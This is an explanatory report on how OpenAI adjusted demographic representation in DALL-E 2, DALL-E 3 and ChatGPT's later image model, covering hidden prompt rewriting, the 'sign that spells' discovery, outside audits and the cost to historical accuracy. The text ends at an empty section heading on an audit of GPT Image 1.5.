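# How OpenAI handles diversity and demographic representation in DALL-E and ChatGPT

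## What did OpenAI change in DALL-E 2 in July 2022, and how do we know?

DALL-E is a series of systems that generate images from a written description, called a prompt. It is made by OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a small group of testers in April 2022. It added DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2023, and ChatGPT has had its own image model since 2025.

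In July 2022 OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 responds to under-specified prompts, which mention people without stating their sex or race. The prompt "a firefighter" states neither, but a picture of a firefighter usually gives an impression of both. DALL-E 2's default outputs, the pictures it tended to produce for such prompts, had leaned towards white people, and towards men or women depending on the job. OpenAI announced the result of the change but not the method, which users inferred from some odd pictures of people holding signs.

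### Where the defaults came from

DALL-E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. It is a diffusion model, which means it learned to recover pictures from random noise. A second network, CLIP, helped by measuring how closely a text and an image match. Given a prompt, DALL-E 2 starts from new random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. The prompt can't specify every detail of a face or a background, so the model fills in the rest based on what usually appeared with similar words in training. Each request for a firefighter produces a different picture because the noise is different, but a large set of these pictures will follow the statistics of the training images, including their skews.

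OpenAI knew this before it released the system. In a "Risks and Limitations" document published with the April preview, it acknowledged that the prompt "a builder" produced mostly men and "a flight attendant" mostly women. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) illustrated the same point with OpenAI's own sample pictures of lawyers and flight attendants.

OpenAI's filtering of the training data had made one skew, towards men, worse. Before training DALL-E 2, the company used automatic classifiers to remove violent and sexual images. To check the effect, its researchers trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with identical settings, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more men than women, and the filtered copy produced almost only men. Filtering had also cut the frequency of the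 word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the filter may have caught more images of women because the original data showed them in sexualised settings more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased themselves.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had cut most. In OpenAI's example, a filter removes half of the cat pictures and three-quarters of the dog pictures from a collection split evenly between the two. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures are of cats, and counting each dog picture twice in training restores the balance. For the real data, the researchers trained a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that an image came from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one. They then weighted each image by *p*/(1 − *p*), so an image with *p* = 0.8 counted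 four times. After this reweighting, "man" and "woman" both appeared in the captions at within about 1% of their original frequency.

But this method aims only to restore the original frequency. It reverses the filter's effect but does not correct any skew already present in the internet's pictures, which OpenAI called a difficult problem beyond the scope of that work.

### Four standards for a set of pictures

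Whether a default is skewed depends on the standard of comparison. A set of pictures could match the training data, the real make-up of the occupation, the world's population, or equal shares for every group. These standards can give very different answers, as they do for "firefighter", the example OpenAI chose for its July announcement.

Suppose the system draws 100 firefighters. The figures in the table are rough. The occupation figures are for the United States, where fewer than one firefighter in ten is a woman. The world figures use United Nations population estimates for 2022 by continent as a crude stand-in for race, since there is no worldwide census of race. The equal shares use the seven groups in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023): white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

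| Standard | Women among 100 firefighters | Race or origin |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Unknown: OpenAI has not released the data | Unknown |
| The occupation (United States) | Fewer than 10 | Mostly white |
| The world's population | About 50 | About 59 from Asia, 18 from Africa |
| Equal shares | 50 | About 14 from each of seven groups |

A system weighted by world population would draw nearly equal numbers of male and female firefighters, but it would not draw equal numbers of each race, because most of the firefighters would be Asian.

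Matching the training data means the company doesn't have to choose a distribution, but the images then reflect whatever people happened to photograph and post. Matching the occupation's demographics gives the most truthful picture of firefighters as a group, although those demographics vary by country. Naik and Nushi also caution that images can match labour statistics and still be unfair, because the real distribution has biases too. Matching the world population favours no single country, and using equal shares represents small groups as much as large ones.

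The occupational standard also has a practical difficulty, because a system could portray firefighters accurately and still seem, to most people who tried it once, to draw only men. DALL-E 2 returned pictures in sets of four. If one firefighter in ten were a woman, which is more than the actual share in the United States, about 66% (0.9⁴) of those sets would contain no women. If half were women, about 6% would.

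### The announcement

On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced "a new technique" to make DALL-E's images of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". That wording matches the third standard, accuracy about humanity as a whole. A system that met this standard would draw about half of its firefighters as women, which is much less accurate about firefighters than drawing 5 or 10 percent of them as women.

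OpenAI said the technique worked "at the system level" whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. This suggests a change in the software around the image model, though the company did not elaborate. The only measurement in the post came from an internal evaluation, in which users were "12x more likely" to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds when the technique was on.

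The ratio is hard to interpret without a starting point. If "likely" refers to a plain proportion, the starting point was at most a little over 8%, because twelve times anything higher would exceed 100%. A rise from 8% to 96% would mean that the technique had nearly solved the problem as users perceived it, while a rise from 1% to 12% would mean that it usually failed. OpenAI did not publish the starting or final percentage, the number of users, the prompts, or whether each user judged one picture or a whole set.

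The evaluation also did not test the stated goal. Users reported whether they noticed people of diverse backgrounds. A set of images with equal shares of each group, or one that overrepresented some groups, could score as well as a set that matched the world's proportions.

The pictures almost certainly changed. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* reported that the prompt "CEO" had produced almost exclusively white men before the update and a much more varied group afterwards. Offert and Phan's *A Sign That Spells* (2022) also describes a visible improvement from 18 July. OpenAI had neither found a better way of sampling from the model nor shifted what the model had learned, although these were the two explanations that seemed open to an outsider.

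### The sign test

Users found the method by ending prompts at a point where an added word would appear as text in the image. If a hidden step adds "black" to the end of every prompt that doesn't specify a race, "a portrait of a teacher" produces a Black teacher, and the user doesn't notice the extra word. But if the prompt is "a person holding a sign that says", the image model receives "a person holding a sign that says black" and paints the word on the sign.

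Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried this prompt and got a Black woman with a sign that said "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022). When he asked for pixel art of a person with a text sign, he got a woman and the word "FEMALE". A third prompt, for a stick figure in front of a sign, produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". In each case the person matched the word, as we would expect if the same words added to the prompt had shaped both.

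On the day of the announcement, Andy Baio posted results from an even simpler prompt, "a sign that spells". According to Offert and Phan, he got people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "Asian" and "female". This doesn't quite fit OpenAI's description, because the prompt doesn't describe a person. The change may have applied to more prompts than the company stated.

Image models can produce lettering that isn't in the prompt, and DALL-E 2 could have picked up "BLACK" from photographs of protest signs. That explanation is less plausible for "FEMALE", and barely plausible for "BLACK MALE" as the caption to a stick figure. Jamie Simon, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that in his experience coherent text rarely appears in a generated image unless it is in the prompt.

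An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to the magazine that the system modified "underspecified" prompts. When a user described a generic person, it added a particular race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population". This is called prompt rewriting, which means automatically changing a user's text before the image model receives it. The statement also confirms that the company meant the world's population literally, as the basis for a set of probabilities.

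OpenAI did not publish the list of words or their weights, or explain how the system decided that a prompt was under-specified. The words "Africa" and "Asian" on Baio's signs suggest that the list mixed places and ethnic labels. It is also unclear how often the system added a word. Baio concluded that it did so for only some prompts, and The Daily Beast described the tell-tale signs as occasional. But people who share striking pictures do not usually count the ordinary ones, and even if the system always added a word, that word would not always appear legibly in the image.

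The method still worked in October 2023, when Offert and Phan (2024) repeated the test for *A sign that spells*, the journal version of their paper. They asked DALL-E 2 for a lawyer holding a sign, and the sign in the image showed a garbled "East Asia".

### Objections to the method

One obvious complaint about the change was its secrecy. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told New Scientist that without transparency about such fixes, people would keep speculating about what a company had done and how it could do better. OpenAI did disclose some details. It had announced that the technique existed and when it applied, and it described the mechanism when a journalist asked. But users could not see the added words, and the company refused to give the magazine access to run its own tests. With DALL-E 3, ChatGPT rewrote the prompts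 and users could read the altered versions.

Another worry was that the extra words would make pictures match the request less closely. Max Woolf, a data scientist, found that images followed prompts less well after the change. The sign pictures are small examples, since nobody had asked for the word "BLACK". Naik and Nushi tested the effect of demographic words more systematically by typing them into DALL-E 2 prompts themselves. The words mostly worked, but about 5% of the images for "male childcare worker" showed women, and at least 9% of those for "black mail carrier" showed white people. Picture quality, which they measured by similarity to real photographs, tended to fall when the added sex ran against the stereotype for the job. The words could also introduce new skews. Asked for a "female announcer", DALL-E 2 drew mostly East Asian women. A hidden step that adds the same words to the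 same model should cause the same problems.

The deepest objection is that OpenAI left the model itself unchanged. Offert and Phan write that the technique "did not fix the model but the user". They see this as part of a wider habit of treating large models as finished accounts of visual culture and correcting the user's words instead. They also argue that the fix, which came as DALL-E 2 became a paid product, served OpenAI's commercial interest and hid racial injustice without confronting it. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford made a similar point when she called the update a "sticking plaster".

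OpenAI also changed the model itself by reweighting the training images, but this corrected only the skew that its own filters had introduced. To address the larger underlying skew, OpenAI added words to the prompt.

Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Daily Beast that the change was "a band-aid" at a technical level and that the bias was still in the system. But she thought it was better than nothing, and saw a case for judging the system by its output, since that is all people see. She answered those who wanted the pictures to mirror the existing workforce by asking what was wrong with reflecting a better world.

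Fiesler's defence seems right for someone who types a prompt into OpenAI's website and looks at the result. But it fails wherever the model runs without the added words, which may well have happened.

### What audits found afterwards

Researchers who tested DALL-E 2 after the change got conflicting results. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, found that occupation prompts produced a range of skin tones and both sexes, but other stereotypes remained. For example, when they asked for a "disabled woman leading a meeting", the woman appeared to be listening to someone else. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, in *Stable Bias*, ranked DALL-E 2 the least diverse of three systems across 146 occupations. Naik and Nushi found that 70% of DALL-E 2's pictures of "a person" were male and that it drew no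 Black people for 72% of the occupations they examined.

The dates of the studies do not explain the conflict. Bianchi and colleagues credit the varied occupations to OpenAI's guardrails, so they were looking at the altered system. Luccioni and colleagues began their project in early 2023. Naik and Nushi used OpenAI's API, which lets other software call the model. OpenAI opened the API to outside developers only in November 2022, so Naik and Nushi's images probably postdate the change too, unless Microsoft, their employer and a major investor in OpenAI, had earlier access.

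The difference between OpenAI's website and its API is a better explanation. Luccioni and colleagues also used the API, and their results are very hard to reconcile with weights based on the world's population. In the middle fifth of their occupations, where women hold about 47% of the jobs in the United States, only 6% of DALL-E 2's pictures fell into the visual clusters that they associated with women. If the system had been adding "female" to half of those prompts, that share should have been several times higher. Most likely, OpenAI rewrote prompts on its own website but rarely or never in the API. Luccioni and colleagues could not check whether anything had altered their prompts before they reached the model.

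## How did ChatGPT rewrite prompts for DALL-E 3, and what did that cost?

From October 2023, when a user asked ChatGPT for a picture, GPT-4, the language model that ran the chat, rewrote the request as a longer prompt, and DALL-E 3 generated the picture from that prompt. OpenAI used the rewriting to vary the people in the pictures, much as it had done with DALL-E 2 by adding words to prompts. ChatGPT stopped working this way in 2025, when its own image model replaced DALL-E 3.

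### From request to picture

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the report on risks and safeguards published with the model, includes the example prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian". When a user types this into ChatGPT, GPT-4 reads it together with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from OpenAI that the user doesn't see. GPT-4 then writes a fuller description, with a setting, a style and perhaps the vet's age, sex and ethnicity. DALL-E 3 receives this description instead of the user's words.

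ChatGPT rewrote prompts to make vague requests more interesting, remove the names of public figures, and add what OpenAI called grounding, which meant specific details that the image model would otherwise fill in itself. For example, changing "a cat dancing to music" to "an orange cat dancing to calypso music" specifies the cat's colour and the kind of music.

OpenAI knew how DALL-E 3 depicted people when a prompt didn't specify their sex or race, because it had given an early version to a small number of users. The people in their pictures were mainly white, young and female, whereas DALL-E 2 had tended to show men. One likely reason for the reversal is that OpenAI had since loosened the training-data filters that had removed many images of women. Another is that some users will have asked for women, and the trial counted those pictures too.

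In response, OpenAI tuned GPT-4's instructions so that the rewritten prompts described people more diversely. It called this a conscious choice and conceded that the result might not match the make-up of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". OpenAI had named the world's population as its standard for DALL-E 2, but for DALL-E 3 it promised "a broad range of identities and experiences" without giving proportions, which is vaguer and easier to meet.

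### What OpenAI's test measured

OpenAI compared six versions of the rewriting. It checked whether each version added sex and race to the prompts that needed them, and how it distributed the sexes and races it added. In four of the versions, another language model reworked GPT-4's prompt before DALL-E 3 received it.

| Extra rewriting model | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
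| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (the version first deployed) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 71.1 | 77.1 |

Each score combines accuracy on several smaller tasks. OpenAI warned that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so a score of 64.0 does not mean that the system handled 64% of prompts correctly. Tuning the instructions alone raised the score by 3.2 points, while an extra rewriting model raised it by at least 10. OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions alone, for reasons of speed, performance and user experience, and so got about a fifth of the improvement it had shown to be possible on this scale.

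The test also scored the text, not the pictures, so the score would not change if GPT-4 wrote "a Black female veterinarian" and DALL-E 3 drew a white man. This could happen, since Naik and Nushi had found that DALL-E 2 sometimes ignored such words. OpenAI published pictures of vets from before and after the tuning, but it did not publish a count, by sex and race, of the people DALL-E 3 drew afterwards.

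### Too little detail and too much

OpenAI published some of its failures, which show why the rewriting was hard to get right. One prompt described a woman playing the violin in a small concert venue beside a man with a guitar, and gave only the man's ethnicity. When the man was "Asian", DALL-E 3 tended to make the violinist Asian too, but it did not make her African when he was "African".

If the rewriting model remedies this by describing everyone in the scene, it has to invent people's traits and can invent too much, which OpenAI called over-grounding. In one example, the model applied a rule about people to a scene that had none, a kingdom of tiny potato kings. The rewritten prompt added a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles, standing among the potato citizens.

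Adding even one well-chosen word to a prompt could change parts of the image it wasn't meant to affect. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park, the man's apparent ethnicity changed as intended, but so did the blurred background.

Removing names caused a different kind of problem. *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, describes a German prompt in which the politician Hannah Neumann speaks to a crowd. The rewritten prompt, in English, replaced her name with "a blonde female politician", although the user had never mentioned hair colour.

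Rewriting can also introduce the stereotypes it is supposed to correct. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), a study of other, newer image models, includes an expanded version of the prompt "a cab driver" that refers to "his weathered face". The user hadn't specified the driver's sex, but the expanded prompt made the driver male before the image model drew anything.

### What outsiders found in the rewritten prompts

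DALL-E 3 users could read the words added to their prompts, while DALL-E 2 users had needed the trick with the signs to discover them. The added words didn't appear in the ordinary chat view, but the API returned a "revised prompt" with each picture, and in the autumn of 2023 ChatGPT used the rewritten prompt as the file name when someone saved an image.

Yennie Jun, an AI researcher who had been one of OpenAI's outside testers, collected those file names for *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation*. In each of six languages, she asked for 20 images of a man, 20 of a woman and 20 of a person. ChatGPT translated every request into English. Two-thirds of the rewritten prompts named an ethnicity, although no request had. "A person" became female in 40% of cases and male in 35%, which is close to balance.

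The distribution was less even in other respects. The rewritten prompts described 35% of the women as young and only 13% as elderly, while the men's ages were more mixed. "Young Asian woman" appeared 23 times, and Jun found the faces and poses nearly identical in many of those pictures. Requests in Zulu led to an African person more than half the time, compared with about a fifth for requests in English, but no request in Korean led to a person described as Korean. Still, Jun judged DALL-E 3 more diverse overall than the two rival systems she tried, and credited the rewriting.

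A few months later, the rewriting looked much less consistent. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024. In the example they printed, "a group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but fewer than half of the 20 pictures from that request showed a range of skin tones. When they asked for just "rich people", the mention of diversity disappeared. When they asked 20 times for "a successful person", none of the rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, sex or age, and all 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young.

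In that last result, GPT-4 added the tailored suit and the office tower, while DALL-E 3 defaulted to a white man because the rewritten prompt didn't specify race or gender. Rewriting prompts hadn't changed the image model's defaults, so they reappeared whenever the rewrite left out a demographic description.

The largest study of the rewritten prompts concerns nationality. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked for people from 206 countries doing five everyday things, and collected both the pictures and the rewritten prompts from the API. The prompts gained ethnic labels such as "African", "Caucasian" and "Hispanic". They also gained the word "traditional", at a rate that depended heavily on the activity:

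| Activity | Rewritten prompts containing "traditional" |
|---|---|
| A couple cooking at home | 88.46% |
| A group drinking coffee in a coffee shop | 31.5% |
| A group jogging | 10.10% |
| A group playing football in a park | 4.33% |
| A person working at home on a laptop | 0.97% |

When a prompt asked for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking a meal, the rewritten version added traditional Saudi clothes, a traditional Saudi dish and geometric patterns in the kitchen. The word "traditional" does not always refer to clothing, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how common traditional dress was. Alsudais also labelled the pictures by hand. When the people pictured wore traditional dress, 50.3% of the rewritten prompts contained "traditional", compared with 16.6% when they didn't.

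This suggests that the rewriting contributed to the costumes, but it can't have been the only cause, because about half of the pictures with traditional dress came from prompts without the word. Alsudais gave the same requests to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which showed traditional dress in 26% of its pictures, compared with 31% for DALL-E 3. The requests in the study already specified a nationality, and adding ethnic detail to such a request makes the picture more stereotyped, not more diverse.

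### Who appeared in the pictures

In *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Sathe, Jain and Sitaram, 2024), researchers at Microsoft prompted DALL-E 3 with 1,016 descriptions of work, such as someone decorating a cake, that left out the worker's sex, race and age. A separate model classified the people in the pictures, and the researchers found no errors in the samples they checked by hand. They also ran the same prompts through Stable Diffusion XL, a rival image generator.

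| | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 751 | 1,001 |
| Female | 123 | 12 |
| White | 497 | 901 |
| Asian | 314 | 1 |
| Black | 197 | 29 |

The remaining pictures were unclear. DALL-E 3's pictures were far more racially varied than its rival's, as one would expect if GPT-4 was adding ethnic labels. They still didn't match the world's population, which is majority Asian, and they still showed about six men for every woman.

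Wan and Chang (2024) found nearly the opposite. For *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, they asked DALL-E 3 for images of one worker at a time, in 20 jobs that people associate with men and 20 associated with women, and paid human annotators to judge the results. About 65% of the figures looked female in the male-typed jobs, such as carpenter and CEO, and 75% in the female-typed jobs, or about 70% overall. These percentages come from the paper's stereotype score, which subtracts the share of figures that go against the stereotype from the share that follow it. The score was −30 for the male-typed jobs and 50 for the female-typed jobs.

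The stereotypes returned when Wan and Chang asked for two people in one picture, such as a CEO on the left and an assistant on the right. About three-quarters of the figures in each kind of job then had the sex stereotypically associated with it. A system can therefore look balanced, or even biased towards women, when it draws people one at a time, but still produce stereotypes when a picture contrasts two roles.

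In later studies, DALL-E 3 drew far more men than women. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared its pictures with Finnish employment statistics. Women made up 3% of the people it drew in occupations with a balanced workforce, and less than half even in occupations where over 90% of the workers are women. *DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 200 invented headlines about career success that mentioned neither sex nor race, and the model tended to draw young men. For a headline about a school janitor who became a superintendent, it drew the same person twice, as a Black janitor and as a white superintendent.

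The wording of the requests most likely explains the disagreement. Baum and Villasenor had seen three words switch the diversity instruction on and off, so GPT-4 could easily treat "one carpenter" differently from a sentence about someone sawing wood. OpenAI could also change GPT-4's instructions at any time. The audits therefore don't support a single figure for the share of women in DALL-E 3's default output.

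### The cost in historical accuracy

In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War, and Google suspended its generation of images of people. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for diversity would cause similar errors in DALL-E 3. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, covers 756 groups of participants in historical events, 600 for testing how race is depicted and 156 for sex.

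To build it, they had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI language model, propose the events and the groups. A program then searched Wikipedia for evidence about each group, and GPT-4o used that evidence to label which races or sexes had taken part and which had predominated. Two people checked 130 of the entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers used the API to ask DALL-E 3 for the faces of representative members of each group. They ran the requests unchanged, then again with each of two diversity instructions. One specified people "from diverse racial groups". The other, called the "irrespective" instruction here, stated that anyone could belong to the group regardless of skin colour or race. FairFace, an automatic classifier, then assigned each face to one of seven racial categories.

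The main score is the share of the seven categories that a picture gets right, by including a race that was there or leaving out one that wasn't. Suppose everyone in the real group was white, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian faces. It correctly includes white faces and leaves out four absent races, so it scores five out of seven, or 71%. The last column of the table gives the average number of surplus races in a picture, converted from another of the researchers' measures.

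| Request to DALL-E 3 | Accuracy on which races were present | Accuracy on which race predominated | Surplus races per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 64.9% | 77.4% | 1.3 |
| "Diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 72.3% | 2.0 |
| "Irrespective" | 56.4% | 72.2% | 2.2 |
| "Diverse racial groups", with retrieved facts | 68.6% | 78.2% | 1.0 |
| "Irrespective", with retrieved facts | 69.5% | 81.1% | 1.0 |

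Each instruction lowered accuracy on which races were present by about eight percentage points, or a little over half a racial category per picture. On average across the two instructions, 55% of the racial entries became more diverse, and nearly two-thirds of those also became less accurate.

Wan and colleagues then tried to fix the errors. Telling a language model to think step by step before writing the image prompt helped somewhat, but the model could identify that only men had taken part in an event and then generate a plan to change that, because the instruction asked for diversity. Adding facts from Wikipedia to the prompt worked better, raising accuracy above what it had been with no diversity instruction.

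Accuracy on sex also fell, from 78.4% to 69.7%, with the "irrespective" instruction. The figures for the other instruction are doubtful, because the paper gives DALL-E 3 and an older version of Stable Diffusion identical scores on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

It is hard to tell how much of this loss of accuracy is due to OpenAI. The researchers wrote the diversity instructions themselves and applied them to every historical group, including those whose members were all of one race, so DALL-E 3 lost accuracy partly because it followed those instructions. OpenAI's own instructions to GPT-4 may have been more or less selective. The API was also already rewriting prompts, so the 64.9% accuracy includes the effect of OpenAI's usual alterations, and the experiment did not test DALL-E 3 without them. The older Stable Diffusion, run without any such rewriting, scored 63.7%.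 This comparison gives no sign that OpenAI's rewriting greatly reduced accuracy, but the two models differ in too many other ways for it to be conclusive.

The repair's success should also be discounted somewhat, because the program found the facts with the same Wikipedia searches that the researchers had used to label the groups. The image prompt therefore contained something close to the correct answers. Even then, DALL-E 3 got about two of the seven categories wrong in an average picture, though some of those errors may have come from FairFace, which had to judge race from how generated faces looked.

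## Are the pictures now more varied, and are they historically accurate?

In OpenAI's tests, the image model it built into ChatGPT in March 2025 drew more varied people than DALL-E 3 and made fewer historical mistakes. Most of the people it drew were still male, and most were white. An outside audit of a later model, GPT Image 1.5, found that almost everyone it drew was white. OpenAI left tests of diversity and historical accuracy out of its reports on two of the models it released in 2026.

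### From rewriting prompts to training the model

DALL-E 3 was a separate diffusion model that received its prompts from ChatGPT. Its replacement, 4o image generation, is part of GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. The same network that learned from text about vets and the American Revolution therefore also draws pictures of them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes 4o image generation as autoregressive, which means that it builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones, much as a language model does with words.

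This also let OpenAI change the defaults through post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour with selected examples. OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples over the following months. If enough of them pair "a firefighter" with a woman, the model becomes more likely to draw a woman for that prompt, without anyone adding words to it. Offert and Phan's complaint about DALL-E 2, that OpenAI had fixed the user and not the model, wouldn't apply to this method. But OpenAI didn't say how many examples it would add, what demographic shares it was aiming for, or whether ChatGPT still added demographic details to prompts.

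Prompt rewriting had become a weak tool by then. *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations* (Spennemann, 2025) compared 430 pictures of museum curators and of women in creative jobs with the prompts ChatGPT had written for them. DALL-E 3 got 15.6% of the specified details wrong. It was fairly reliable with glasses and clipboards, but less so with age. ChatGPT specified an age for 16 of the 200 women in creative jobs, and DALL-E 3 got 8 of those wrong. Of the other 184 women, 168 looked to be in their twenties.

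ChatGPT also often left the person's sex out of its prompts to DALL-E 3. In an earlier study of 640 pictures of librarians and curators, Spennemann found that the prompts for only 79, about one in eight, stated a sex. The requests were for a "typical" professional, which may encourage stereotypes, but the results show how often ChatGPT left this detail to DALL-E 3's defaults.

### OpenAI's comparison with DALL-E 3

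OpenAI gave both systems under-specified prompts for one person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. It then used automated tools to sort the people in the pictures by sex, race and skin tone.

| Share of people drawn | DALL-E 3, single people | 4o, single people | DALL-E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
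| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian | 7% | 4% | 13% | 7% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |

The racial mix of the people pictured changed much more than the sex ratio. In pictures of one person, the white share fell by 23 percentage points and the Black share rose by 19. The combined share of the three Asian categories in the table fell, although most of the world's people live in Asia. The new model's white share was closer to that of the world population, the standard OpenAI had used for DALL-E 2, but its Asian share was further away.

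OpenAI had stopped using that standard. It said its data did not imply a single correct balance, and that it eventually wanted pictures from under-specified prompts to reflect each user's location. A request for "a doctor" might then produce different people in Lagos and Oslo. Users in a country with little ethnic variety could see less varied pictures than before, even if the system worked as OpenAI intended.

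DALL-E 3's poor result probably includes the effect of prompt rewriting. OpenAI said that some prompts produced no picture because a chat model had to call DALL-E 3 as a tool, which suggests that OpenAI tested it through ChatGPT or something similar. If so, 90% of the people pictured alone were white even with a chat model rewriting the prompts.

### Variety within a single prompt

OpenAI used two other measures because the overall shares don't show whether repeating the same request produces pictures of different kinds of people. A system could draw only male builders and only female nurses and still produce equal numbers of men and women.

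Heterogeneous output frequency is the share of prompts that gave more than one value of a trait, such as both men and women, in 20 runs. Shannon entropy measures how evenly the pictures are spread across the groups. It is 0 if every picture shows the same group and 1 if the groups have equal shares. The formula is −Σ *p* log *p*, divided by log *k* to make the maximum 1, where *p* is each group's share and *k* is the number of groups.

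| Trait | Prompts | Heterogeneous outputs, DALL-E 3 | Heterogeneous outputs, 4o | Entropy, DALL-E 3 | Entropy, 4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Single people | 35% | 46% | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Sex | Groups | 95% | 100% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Race | Single people | 52% | 85% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Race | Groups | 80% | 100% | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The new model did better on every line. But its entropy for sex among single people, 0.27, looks too low, because a split of 79% men and 21% women has an entropy of −(0.79 log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 log₂ 0.21), or about 0.74.

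This is probably because OpenAI calculated the entropy for each prompt and then took the average, as its description suggests. If 79 out of 100 prompts always produced men and the other 21 always produced women, the pooled pictures would have an entropy of 0.74, but each prompt would have an entropy of 0, so the average would also be 0. The real model was somewhere between this extreme and one in which every prompt produced the same mix of men and women.

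The other measure supports this reading. If every prompt had a 21% chance of producing a woman, fewer than 1% of prompts would give 20 men in a row (0.79²⁰), so about 99% would count as heterogeneous. OpenAI found that 46% did, so more than half of the prompts gave the same sex all 20 times.

The new model produced both sexes for more prompts than DALL-E 3 did, but the results for those prompts were still far from balanced. Prompts that produced only one sex have zero entropy, so the mixed ones must have averaged about 0.59 (0.27/0.46), roughly the entropy of 17 people of one sex and 3 of the other. The same calculation for DALL-E 3 gives about 18 and 2.

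Race depended less on the prompt than sex did. The pooled racial shares for single people have an entropy of about 0.53, not far above the 0.36 that OpenAI reported. Someone who repeatedly asked for a picture of a doctor was therefore more likely to see a change of race than a change of sex.

Heterogeneous output frequency is also an easy test to pass, since one woman among 19 men counts as much as an even split. A prompt that produces a woman only 3% of the time would pass nearly half the time (1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%). Prompts for groups pass even more easily, because 20 pictures of three construction workers give 60 chances for an exception. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts or the margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller differences are.

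### Why DALL-E 3 went from mostly women to mostly men

OpenAI's 2023 trial of DALL-E 3 had produced mostly women, but its 2025 test found the same system drawing 86% men.

The choice of prompts probably explains most of this. Users in the trial chose their own requests, while the 2025 test used set prompts such as "a doctor", many of which may have been strongly associated with men. OpenAI had also adjusted the rewriting instructions since the trial. The trial better reflects what users saw, but the set prompts show more clearly which sex the system depicted by default.

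DALL-E 3's results in other studies vary just as much with the prompts. *BAFIS* (2026), a study of occupational bias in image models, found equal numbers of men and women in DALL-E 3's pictures. Across the models it tested, bias by sex was stronger with English prompts, and bias by ethnicity was stronger with German ones.

### The test for historical mistakes

Some prompts imply a person's race and sex without stating them. "The founding fathers" implies white men, because the men who founded the United States were white. Google's Gemini also got the founders wrong in February 2024, and its errors that month made the problem a public issue. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a variety of people but had failed to account for cases where variety was clearly wrong.

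In 2025, OpenAI tested for the same problem using prompts whose subjects should always have the same demographic traits, including "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". It measured how often the pictures showed those traits. DALL-E 3 scored 92% and the new model 97%. OpenAI said the new model had saturated the test, meaning there was little room for a higher score.

The new model was more varied on open prompts and more accurate on historical ones. Wan and colleagues had found that accuracy fell when they added a diversity instruction to every historical request, but a system can avoid that loss by varying demographics only when the request leaves them open. Building the image model into GPT-4o may have helped it distinguish these requests, since GPT-4o can identify the founders. OpenAI's comparison can't confirm that, because the two systems differed in many other ways.

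The test is also narrow. Every prompt has a demographically uniform right answer, such as white men for the founding fathers, so the test can detect when a model adds people who weren't there but not when it leaves out people who were. For example, historians estimate that as many as a quarter of the cowboys in the nineteenth-century American West were Black, but a model that drew only white cowboys would lose no points. DoFaiR, Wan and colleagues' benchmark, does penalise such omissions, which is one reason DALL-E 3 scored only about 65% on it. Even the 97% is only partly a measure of historical accuracy, because one of the prompts, "A stereotypical Indian person", isn't historical.

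OpenAI applied this standard of historical accuracy only when the user hadn't specified the person's traits. If someone asks for a Black George Washington, perhaps for a play's poster, OpenAI expects the model to draw him.

### An outside audit of GPT Image 1.5

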